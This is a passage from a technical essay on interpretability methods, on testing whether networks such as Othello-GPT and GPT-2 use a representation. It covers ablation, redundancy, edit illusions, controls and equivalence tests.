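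They require the output to stay the same whichever combination of the remaining pieces they remove. Removing only one piece at a time would miss two copies that can substitute for each other, and removing all the pieces at once would be a weaker test because two with opposite effects might cancel. Since they can't try every combination, they use gradient ascent to find the mixture of full and partial removals that changes the output most.

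A thorough search found very damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces. The KL divergence between the altered and intact predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. However, Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard complete robustness as desirable, and a strong enough search might find combinations that disrupt the network without removing any real substitute.

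After a null result, one could search for a set of components M whose removal does much more damage when the world representation S is also removed. The search would maximise Δ(S ∪ M) − Δ(M), where Δ is the damage from removing a set. This score would be high for a set that contains the other copies of the representation, but not for one that wrecks the network regardless of S. The search would still need random representations of the same size as a control, because a flexible search can find some interaction with almost anything.

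### When the rules provide several routes

Ablating a fact can leave the output unchanged even if the network has only one copy of every fact, because the world's rules may give several reasons for the same output. In Sudoku, every digit from 1 to 9 must appear once in each row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid. If an empty cell already has a 7 in both its row and its column, a network that loses its record of the 7 in the row can still use the 7 in the column to rule out a 7 in that cell.

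Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of solved Sudoku puzzles. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles. In the middle layers, linear probes detected with perfect accuracy whether a given digit was present in a given row, column or box. Probes for the digit in each cell were only about 80% accurate, which suggests that the network represents the board more by the rows, columns and boxes that the rules apply to than by cell.

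To test whether the network uses this code, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 positions in which it was about to place a digit. They replaced three coordinates in the residual stream, so that the digit appeared to be present already in the cell's row, column and box:

x′ = x + Σ (w·x₂ − w·x) w, summed over the three probe directions w

The new values came from x₂, the activation one step later, after the digit was on the board. At layer 4 the edit lowered the logit of the planned move by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The network's top prediction changed in more than 99% of cases, and in 73% of cases the new prediction was a legal move on the original board.

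The edit shows that the network uses at least some of this code, but not that it uses all three parts. If the network didn't use the column part, the changes to the row and box could still rule out the move. Marking the digit as present in only the row, column or box would test each part separately, because one reason is enough to exclude a digit. Erasing a digit's presence is a harder test, because the digit becomes allowed only if no other reason excludes it.

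Kniazev and Fijalkow also ablated three attention heads that specialise in particular regions of the grid. For digits already present in a head's own rows, columns or box, the logits of illegal moves rose by 0.94 to 1.69. In a comparison region, they fell by 0.11 to 0.22.

These effects are visible partly because they are measured in logits. Suppose a legal move and an illegal move would both have a logit of 15, but the row and column each lower the illegal move's logit by 10, leaving it at −5. Removing the row's influence raises it to 5, and removing the column's as well raises it to 15. Each removal adds 10 to the logit, so the interaction is zero. In probabilities, the interaction is large. If these are the only two moves available, the illegal move has a probability of about 0.005% after the first removal and 50% after the second. A test that only counts illegal predictions would therefore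 miss the row's influence.

### Choosing inputs with one route

Othello has the same kind of redundancy, because a move can be legal along any of eight lines from its square. If a row and a diagonal would both trap discs, the network may still use the row to predict the move after the neurons that detect the diagonal are disabled. When only the diagonal would trap discs, disabling those neurons should make the network much less likely to predict the move.

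*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* uses this idea. The researchers fitted a small decision tree to each MLP neuron to predict its activation from the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The trees can be turned into rules such as "this square is empty, the next one is theirs and the one after is mine", so the researchers could look up which neurons respond to a particular line.

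For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that would make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons for one pattern, setting them to zero, and compared two groups of positions from 500 games:

- In the test positions, the chosen pattern was present and the other was absent.
- In the control positions, the other pattern was present and the chosen one was absent.

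Both patterns were equally far from the centre of the board, and the researchers assigned the diagonal to the test or control role at random. Results were weaker for squares next to the centre, perhaps because those squares share more neurons. For the other 48 squares, the average effects on the move were:

| Effect of the ablation | Test positions | Control positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
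| Fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value (% of cases) | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| Probability below 1% of its original value (% of cases) | 7.7 | 0.76 |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 0.16 | 0.065 |

The neurons matter much more when their own pattern makes the move legal. But someone who measured only accuracy would see the last row as a null result, because a prediction counts as an error only when an illegal move outranks a legal one. In one example, the ablation lowered a legal move's logit from 8.56 to 4.05, cutting its odds against the other moves about 90-fold. The prediction still counted as correct because the illegal moves' logits were lower, at around 2.2.

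The researchers conclude from the incomplete effect that the network has other prediction mechanisms they haven't found. The way they selected positions may also have reduced the effect. They excluded only one alternative pattern, so a move in the test group could still be legal along another of the eight lines, or along the control line with two or more trapped discs, since the control pattern covers only a single trapped disc. If half the test positions had such an alternative, disabling a perfect detector might have little effect there. Testing only moves that are legal along exactly one line would show how much of the shortfall this explains.

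A test of a single board square can use the same principle:

1. For every position, use the rules to list the legal moves and all the lines that make each one legal.
2. Select moves that have exactly one line, where the tested square is one of the discs on that line.
3. Ablate the square's state and measure the change in the probability of those moves.
4. Repeat the measurement for moves that have a second line without the tested square.

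Suppose a move to F5 in Othello is legal only because it traps an opposing disc on E5 against a disc on D5. A network that uses its record of E5 should give F5 a lower probability when that record is removed. If F5 were also legal along a diagonal, the change should be much smaller. Comparing the two kinds of position at similar move numbers would help, because positions where a move is legal along only one line may be more common at some stages of the game.

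Kniazev and Fijalkow's study of Sudoku includes another control, which compares two moves on the same board. They selected 1,000 positions where two cells each had only one possible digit, then ablated the last-layer neurons tied to the cell that the network was about to fill. The logit of that move fell by 11.4, while the logit of the other cell's move rose by 0.66. General damage to the network would probably have lowered both. A similar control in Othello could compare a move that depends on the ablated square with another legal move on the same board that doesn't.

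Choosing inputs can isolate one reason for a move, but it can't separate two copies of the same reason. Whenever E5 holds an opposing disc, every accurate copy of that fact in the network will encode it. If an ablation still has no effect when the rules allow only one reason for the move, we have to remove the remaining copies together.

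## Editing instead of removing, and the false positives that follow

Removing every copy of a representation requires knowing where they all are. An edit, which replaces the represented state with a different one, can change the output after reaching only some of the copies. But edits can also produce false positives, where the output changes even though the network doesn't normally use the representation.

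### A vote among three copies

Suppose a network holds three copies of the fact that a disc is "mine". Each copy is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and removing a copy sets it to 0. A later component adds the copies and follows the sign of the sum.

| Intervention | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | mine |
| One copy removed | 2 | mine |
| Two copies removed | 1 | mine |
| All copies removed | 0 | none |
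| One copy changed | 1 | mine |
| Two copies changed | −1 | yours |
| All copies changed | −3 | yours |

When a network's output follows the majority of three copies, removing copies has no effect until all three are gone, because any that remain still carry the original value. Changing two copies is enough to change the output, because they outnumber the third. Someone who knew about only two of the copies would therefore get a null result from removing both and a clear effect from changing both.

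Changing all the copies gives the later component the same input it would get if the disc really were "yours". If the output still doesn't change, either nothing that affects the output uses these copies, or the edit missed other copies that outweigh them.

Edits don't always work better than removals. In the toy network with two standing copies, changing one copy from 1 to 0 is the same as removing it, and only the reverse edit, from 0 to 1, changes the output. This is a reason to test edits in both directions.

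The simplest way to change every copy of a fact in an activation vector is to replace the whole vector with one from another input, which is called whole-state patching. This changes even the copies that nobody has found, including non-linear ones. But it also changes everything else that differs between the two inputs, so the inputs should differ only in the fact under test. Such pairs are easy to write for many language tasks but harder to find in Othello.

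Researchers therefore often swap only the coordinate along one direction v:

x′ = x + (v·xₛ − v·x) v

Here x comes from the input under test and xₛ from the other input, called the source. A common way to choose v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains v until the swap makes the network give the desired answer. This training can find directions that change the output in ways the intact network doesn't use.

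### A pathway that is normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen. For a swap to change the output, the two inputs must differ along v, and moving along v must affect later layers. A single direction can get these two properties from two unrelated ones:

- A disconnected direction differs between the inputs, but nothing later reads it.
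- A dormant direction can change the output, but has nearly the same value on every real input.

If v lies halfway between them, the swap detects the difference along the disconnected direction and adds half of it to the dormant one.

Their toy network has three hidden units and outputs whatever number x it receives. The hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number. Suppose the input is 1 and the source input is 5:

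| Direction swapped | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap gives exactly the source's answer, although h₃, the only unit that normally carries the number to the output, still has its old value.

Removal can be misleading here too. Setting both h₁ and h₂ to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting only the coordinate along the halfway direction to zero gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the network uses this direction. So when a single direction has a large effect, it is worth removing the whole plane that contains its two suspected parts.

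Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in which name came first, and trained two directions to make the wrong name more likely than the right one. One direction was in the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The other was in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much each swap reduced the right name's advantage over the wrong one, with 100% meaning that the two names became equally likely.

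| Part swapped | Layer-8 MLP (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The part of it that later components read | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The part they don't read | 0 | 13.9 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The MLP turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations can't affect anything later. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the learned direction kept most of its effect without the part that the three name movers don't read, and swapping the whole vector had a similar effect.

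Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

### Unused or cancelling?

The same toy network can also be described by replacing h₁ and h₂ with two directions, one along their sum and one along their difference. Both directions carry the input number and affect the output, but one contributes x and the other −x. The plane therefore contains two active features that cancel, as when an opposing unit completely cancels a signal. The network's computation is the same under either description.

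Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but consider cancellation unlikely in GPT-2. They expect such directions in nearly every MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, and they would find it surprising if all those MLPs contained strong features that cancelled almost exactly. The result with random weights also suggests that linear algebra alone can produce these directions.

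In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They also argue that the illusions Makelov and colleagues observed came from how that team trained and evaluated its directions.

Their first objection is a good reason not to reject a direction just because later layers can't read part of it, since the direction one component writes a feature along needn't exactly match the one a later component reads. But the dispute matters less when deciding whether the intact network relied on the MLP. Swapping the MLP's whole activation didn't move the model towards the wrong name, so the MLP made little net contribution to this distinction, whether its features were unused or cancelled each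 other out.

Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because every update at a given position passes through it.

### Parasite features

A learned edit can also connect two features that the network does use, but for different purposes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that seems to choose between "is" and "are" by the subject's gender. Ordinary English models represent both gender and number, but gender doesn't determine the verb.

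The problem arises when an edit reads one direction and writes another:

x′ = x + [r·(xₛ − x)] w

An ordinary swap uses the same direction for r and w. More flexible linear maps let them differ, so r can detect gender while w also changes number. Suppose the gender coordinate is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and w adds three units of "plural" for each unit of gender. Replacing the "man" coordinate with the "woman" coordinate in a sentence about a man raises gender by two units, which adds six units of "plural", and the model may write "are".

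Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create such a feature whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Unlike a dormant direction, the direction that controls the output may be active in ordinary use.

To see how easily this happens, they trained edits that combined a rotation with a flexible linear map on just two dimensions. In Pythia-1B, the edits made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotation alone had a weaker effect.

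They also tested a more plausible feature, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the 7 and 4 make 11, so 1 is carried into the tens. Replacing this carry with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone couldn't do this reliably in Llama-3.1-8B, but the more flexible map could.

Two further results suggest that the map had not found the model's own carry:

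- Removing the two-dimensional subspace it used lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ten random subspaces of the same size gave 99.12% ± 0.13.
- The researchers trained new edits to make the same carry signal change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time.

The second result is more convincing. A model has no reason to add or subtract 3 when a carry changes, so the method's success with 10 is weak evidence about how the model normally adds. The ablation produced close to a null result, and Sutter and colleagues note that other components could have compensated. If ±0.13 is a standard deviation, the ablation's result is about 2.5 standard deviations below the random average, so the subspace may matter slightly.

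The researchers also moved test prompts to points throughout the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the model's outputs. For the parasite features, one diagonal separated the inputs and the other separated the outputs. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Plotting the subspace can therefore reveal a false connection even when the success rate is high.

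### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Non-linear maps make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm can be matched to any network if five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
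3. At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions help explain why. If every input has a unique activation, a flexible enough map can carry out the proposed algorithm itself, in place of the network. It can work out the input from the activation, calculate any variable in the algorithm, and choose an activation that produces the required answer.

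In practice, such maps can fit networks that don't solve the task. In one task, networks had to judge whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. Non-linear maps matched a proposed algorithm more than 80% of the time in randomly initialised networks. On the name-prediction task, they reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models, while linear maps approached perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

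On the name task, the non-linear maps generalised poorly when the training and test sets had no names in common. Anyone using such a map should therefore test it on new inputs and on an untrained network. If it succeeds on an untrained network, its success on the trained one is weak evidence of what training produced.

If a linear edit has no effect, the network might still encode the board non-linearly. Trying more flexible edits until one works wouldn't confirm this, though, because a sufficiently flexible edit could produce the desired moves even if the network didn't use the board at all.

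### Damage that looks like use

Large removals can produce false positives without any training. Almost any network fails after a large enough removal, as BERT did in the most extreme case of amnesic probing. The drop in accuracy then shows that the removal damaged the network, but not necessarily that the network used the representation.

Each of the following controls guards against a different mistake:

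| Control | Mistake it guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions or sets, matched for size | Thinking that the representation matters when any change of that size would have the same effect | A learned edit that uses a dormant pathway |
| Random sets, matched for damage | Thinking that a later response is specific when any equally harmful removal would cause it | Damage of a different kind |
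| Unrelated outputs | Mistaking general damage for the loss of one fact | Damage limited to similar outputs |
| The specific answer that the new state implies | Counting any wrong answer as a successful edit | Dormant pathways and parasite features |
| Naturally occurring activations | Taking an effect that the edit creates for one that the network normally produces | Real copies that other positions outvote |

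Removing the same number of directions can change the activation by very different amounts. Suppose a coordinate for a board square has a standard deviation of 4, while a typical random coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5. Removing the board coordinate causes an average squared change of 16, compared with 0.25 for the random one. To match the larger change, one could remove 64 random directions or push the activation the same distance along one of them. Trying both is useful because removing 64 directions may destroy many more kinds of information.

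When the unrelated outputs are moves that don't depend on the edited square, researchers should compare their logits with one another, because probabilities change even when the edit works as intended. If an edit makes a move with 20% probability illegal, the other moves' probabilities rise by a quarter to keep the total at 100%.

Checking for a specific answer is especially useful because random damage rarely produces that answer. But learned edits can pass too easily, because their training may reward it. It also helps to swap between inputs that agree on the fact, which should leave the output unchanged. In a test where Sutter, Yao and colleagues made a sentence's topic control its apparent sentiment, even swaps within the same topic changed the output.

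### Comparing an edit with natural activations

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned edit with whole-state patching, which replaces the network's entire state at the same place with the state from another input. The replacement contains everything the network computed there for that other input, and it hasn't been trained to have a larger effect on the output.

Swapping a learned direction between two activations can change the output more than swapping the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the activations and g the gradient of the output. For small changes, swapping a unit direction d changes the output by about (g·d)(d·Δ). If Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), swapping the whole activation has an effect of 1, but swapping only the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.207. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, so leaving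 it out makes the effect larger.

If g is (0, 1), the output doesn't depend on the part of the activation that changed. Patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. The halfway direction again combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

The excess is common. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for the source's answer. In six small language models, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of these combinations, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of the learned direction's effects there were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

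Some differences were large, however. In one set of movie reviews, replacing the whole state at a verb produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while editing along the learned direction produced 86%. Most of that excess disappeared when the researchers froze later attention patterns, because the edit had changed how strongly the last word attended to the verb.

The training objective explains much of the excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole state's effect, it usually came close. The difference between two classes' average activations, which requires no such training, also gave effects close to the whole state's on most tasks. The linear probe directions used to edit Othello-GPT have a similar advantage, because they were fitted to the board rather than to the predicted moves. A large edit along such a direction can still push the activation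 outside its normal range, so the size of the edit needs checking.

The comparison works well for the parasitic link between gender and verb number. A natural switch from "man" to "woman" changes the whole state but shouldn't make the verb plural, so a learned edit that makes it plural must be adding something. For addition, the comparison is harder to interpret because the state from another sum may already contain that sum's answer.

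Comparing the effect of editing one direction with the effect of editing the whole state isn't enough to tell whether the edit is faithful. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Their residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole vector, but they considered it faithful on other evidence.

Redundancy also limits the comparison. Suppose five copies of a fact at different positions each add +1 to a sum, and the sign of the sum determines the answer. Replacing the whole state at one position can change that copy's value to −1, which lowers the sum from 5 to 3 and leaves the answer the same. A learned edit might push the copy to −5, which makes the sum −1 and changes the answer. The edit is unnatural, but the network does use the copy.

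Tanyel and Ayvaz partly allow for this by also measuring what each region adds when they patch it together with one other region of the same layer. Patching two regions would be enough with three copies, because changing two copies reverses the vote, but with five copies a natural edit has to change at least three together.

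## Deciding that a representation is unused

Ablations can't prove that a network never uses a representation. A 512-dimensional residual stream has infinitely many directions in which another copy could lie, so a tester who has removed four copies can't rule out a fifth. The tester can conclude only that the interventions tried changed the measured output by less than a stated amount on the inputs tested.

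*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search of four language models for the connections that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. In each model, the researchers removed the smallest set of connections that could largely reproduce the behaviour by itself. The same search on the remaining connections found almost nothing. They conclude only that their method reveals no strong, compact backup, since one might still appear with another objective, other data or a much larger set of connections. Running the same search on GPT-2 small's name task, where backups do exist, would make the result more informative by showing whether the method can find them.

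### Positive controls

A null result means little if the procedure would also miss a representation that the network does use. A positive control checks this by running the same procedure, unchanged, on a representation that the network is known to use. For Othello-GPT, a suitable control is a board square whose representation, when edited in the middle layers, changes the predicted moves as the rules require. The control should match the tested square in layer, replacement value and type of position.

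A procedure that detects a large effect may still miss a small one. If removing the control square's state lowers a move's logit by 2, the tester can also try removing only a tenth of that state. If the effect is roughly proportional, the logit should fall by about 0.2, and the procedure should still detect the drop.

An easy control also can't show whether the procedure handles redundancy. GPT-2 small's name movers are a better test, because their backups hide most of the damage from ablating them. A procedure fails this test if it leads to the conclusion that the name movers are unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the same circuit to test methods that search for backups. One measure is average precision, which is higher when a method ranks the eight known backups nearer the top of its list of 141 heads. A random order would score about 0.06. GradDrop, which uses only the intact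 network, scored 0.098, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.557.

The miss rate on positive controls determines how strongly a null result supports the conclusion that a representation is unused. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network uses a representation, and the procedure gives a null result for 95% of unused representations. If it also gives a null result for 60% of used ones, then after a null result the chance that the network uses the representation is still 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95), or 39%. If the procedure misses only 7% of used ones, that chance falls to 7%.

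The procedure also needs negative controls, because one that always returned "used" would pass every positive control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using the standard analysis of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on networks with randomised weights or on otherwise scrambled versions of the trained network. Twenty such runs can be enough, because if the trained network's result exceeds all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

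### Networks with planted circuits

In a trained network, even a good positive control depends on earlier interpretability work being right. Researchers can avoid this by building a network instead of training one. The tool Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so the builder knows exactly what each part does. But compiled networks look little like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they use only a small part of their activations for the task.

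Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to follow known programs. (This is a different team from the one that froze backup heads in Pythia.) Their method works as follows:

1. Assign each variable in the program to a component of the transformer.
2. Run both on one input, but give one variable the value it would have on a second input. Penalise the transformer if its output differs from the program's.
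3. Swap the activation of a component with no assigned variable, and penalise any change from the correct output.
4. Penalise ordinary errors as well.

Step 3 is the paper's addition to an earlier method. Without it, a network could pass the other tests while unassigned components still affected its answers. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the name task.

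Even with a known circuit, the type of ablation affects which components appear to matter. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues found that only the components assigned to the circuit mattered under mean ablation, but that some others also did under zero ablation. They say that this may mean their circuits aren't entirely true, but it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

These networks are a poor test for redundancy because their training discourages it. Step 2 penalizes any backup that restores the original answer after a swap, and step 3 penalizes any spare copy that could drive the output. Single ablations should therefore work unusually well on these networks.

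Researchers could use the same training to build redundancy into a network. The program could be y = 4·min(1, a + b), with *a* and *b* assigned to different heads, or it could contain a dormant backup. Training would also have to swap *a* and *b* together, because single swaps could miss a third copy that acts only when both are missing. This would provide the kind of shared test case that Mueller asked for.

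Researchers can measure a miss rate with planted circuits, but a small set gives only a rough estimate. If a procedure finds the redundancy in all 40 networks tested, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, since a procedure with that rate would find all 40 about 5% of the time (0.928⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). The InterpBench networks are also very small, and each runs only one algorithm. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them won't work on large language models, but success on them is weaker evidence that a method will work on large models.

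### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An ablation may show no statistically significant effect only because it was tested on too few positions. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that a test can't support an effect of exactly zero but can reject effects large enough to matter. The tester chooses a margin δ and runs two one-sided tests, one to reject effects of −δ or below and another to reject effects of +δ or above. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ.

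For example, suppose an ablation lowers a move's logit by an average of 0.03, the change has a standard deviation of 1.2 across positions, and the margin is 0.2. With 400 independent positions, the standard error is 1.2/√400 = 0.06, and the 90% interval is 0.03 ± 1.645 × 0.06. These illustrative cases show the four possible outcomes:

| Positions | Mean fall in logit | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
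|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | −0.25 to 0.31 | −0.30 to 0.36 | Undetermined |
| 400 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 | −0.09 to 0.15 | Smaller than the margin |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Not zero, but smaller than the margin |
| 400 | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.47 | Larger than the margin |

An ordinary significance test would give "no effect" for the first two rows, although the data in the first are compatible with a fall of 0.3. The third row would be significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoided such tests because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would count as significant.

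Lakens also gives a formula for the number of positions. For paired measurements, and if the true effect is zero, the test needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (SD/δ)²

where z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate, and z₂ is 1.28 for an 80% chance of success or 1.645 for 90%. Here SD/δ is 6, so the test needs about 310 positions for an 80% chance and 390 for 90%. Halving the margin would multiply both numbers by four.

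These calculations assume that the positions are independent. Suppose the 400 positions are 20 from each of 20 games, and changes within a game have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, and the 90% interval widens to between −0.19 and 0.25, so the result becomes undetermined. Taking one position per game avoids the problem.

Choosing the margin is harder than running the test. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, say that researchers should set it on practical grounds before they see the data. For an ablation, a fraction of the effect on the positive control is a sensible choice. Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study can reliably detect when there is no better basis. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe using a margin of ±0.03, twice a tolerance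 it had measured across each model's top three layers.

A control can show that an equivalence margin is too wide. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route each token to specialised parts of the network. Five of ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03 or 0.05. The paper also tested a different kind of router, which lowered the loss by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). This control fails the equivalence test at 0.03 but would pass at 0.05, so the test with the widest margin would miss a difference that the experiment found.

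Another approach is to report the narrowest margin the data support. In the example with 400 positions, this is 0.03 + 1.645 × 0.06, or about 0.13. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* prefers this approach because researchers don't have to choose the margin themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such figures, but treats them as "exclusion bounds", since the data alone can't show that an effect of 0.13 is too small to matter. A report can give both the chosen margin and this bound.

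A finding of equivalence for one ablation applies only to that ablation. If a network always carries two copies of a representation, removing one has no effect, however many inputs the tester uses. The later checks, such as removing both copies, need the same statistical test. The tester should also compare the average absolute change with the change from ablating random directions of the same size.

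### The late game in Othello

In Othello-GPT's late game, two good experiments can seem to give opposite results. Nanda and colleagues reasoned that a network that uses the board to choose legal moves should compute the board first. For each position, they found the earliest layer at which their linear probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the unembedding to every layer to find the earliest one at which the top-scoring moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the legal moves could sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on.

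The test counts a board as correct only if the probe gets all 64 squares right. A probe that gets each square right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, passes only 73% of the time. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser standards, one requiring 90% of the squares to be right and the other requiring only the squares that make each legal move playable. The pattern remained, so the strict standard doesn't explain it.

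They suggest that a shortcut may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. The network might, for example, combine "this square is empty" with "discs of mine surround it". The probes also become less accurate near the end. The network may compute less of the board because it has a shortcut, or it may have learned the shortcut because the board is hard to compute.

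The network still seems to use the board after move 30, despite this apparent evidence that it stops. Board edits worked nearly as well after that point as over the whole game, leaving an average of only 0.112 errors. If the shortcut alone determined the moves, the edits should have changed very little.

Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may contain several circuits for predicting legal moves, or it may make a rough prediction with simple circuits in early layers and later refine it using its representation of the board. Parallel circuits do occur elsewhere. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in which several pathways simultaneously write the same answer, each using a different part of the text.

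A small hypothetical model shows how the shortcut and the edits could both be real. Suppose the shortcut gives 4 points to any empty square that looks playable, and the board representation subtracts 6 points if it shows that the move would trap nothing.

| Situation | From the shortcut | From the board | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal move | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Legal move, board state removed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
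| Legal move, board edited to make it illegal | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Illegal move that looks playable | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Illegal move that looks playable, board state removed | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Removing the board state affects only illegal moves that look playable, so a tester who looked only at legal moves would find no effect, even though editing the board state changes those moves completely. If the illegal moves make up 5% of all the squares that look playable, a 6-point effect on them is an average effect of only 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points.

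"Othello-GPT uses the board" is therefore too vague to test. A useful claim specifies the property of the board, the stage of the game and the output affected. The network could use emptiness throughout and ownership mainly in the first half, or use ownership late in the game only to rule moves out. Nobody has tested that last possibility, and the published edits don't settle it, because they show only that the network can follow the board code at that stage.

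### An order for the checks

The tester should write down the representation, inputs, outputs and margin before running any test. The table lists the tests in order, and each one makes sense only if the earlier ones went as described.

| Observation | What it rules out | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure misses the positive control | Nothing | Improve the removal until it detects the control |
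| It detects the control, but the interval for the tested state crosses the margin | Only effects outside the interval | Add independent inputs |
| The interval lies inside the margin | That this removal, by itself, costs more than the margin | Train new probes on the ablated activations |
| New probes still read the state | A complete removal | Erase the state more thoroughly and start again |
| New probes fail at the ablated layer but succeed later | A copy at the ablated layer that such probes can read | Remove the state at later layers and earlier positions too |
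| The state stays gone, and so does any effect | Restoration in a form that the probes can read | Try several doses, and freeze the components that respond |
| Freezing reveals no loss | Compensation by the frozen components | Remove other possible copies as well, on inputs with only one route to the output |
| Joint removal does no more damage than removing the other copies alone | Substitution by those copies | Edit the state in both directions, and patch in whole states from other inputs |
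| Edits and patches stay inside the margin | A copy at those places that can change the output by itself | Repeat for other outputs and contexts, then report a limited negative verdict |

If any of these interventions has an effect larger than the margin, and matched controls don't, the tester should stop trying to show that the representation is unused. The step at which the effect appears suggests why the first ablation missed it. The tester can also try an edit first as a quick screen, since a clear success makes it unlikely that the representation is unused. An early failure is much weaker evidence, because other copies may outweigh the one the edit changed.

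### One square from null result to verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether an Othello network uses its record of the disc on E5 when it scores the move F5. In each test position, F5 is legal only because it traps an opposing disc on E5. The researcher uses 400 positions from moves 15 to 30 and 400 from moves 45 to 58, each from a different game.

The output is F5's logit minus the average logit of the board's legal moves that don't depend on E5. The margin is 0.2, a tenth of the effect the researcher expects from a control square. Every standard error is 0.06, so each 90% interval extends 0.10 on either side of the estimate.

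| Intervention | Control square | E5, moves 15–30 | E5, moves 45–58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out one direction after layer 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Erase all linear information after layer 5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Erase it at layers 5 to 7 and at earlier positions | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.03 |
| The same, with responding components frozen | – | – | 0.06 |
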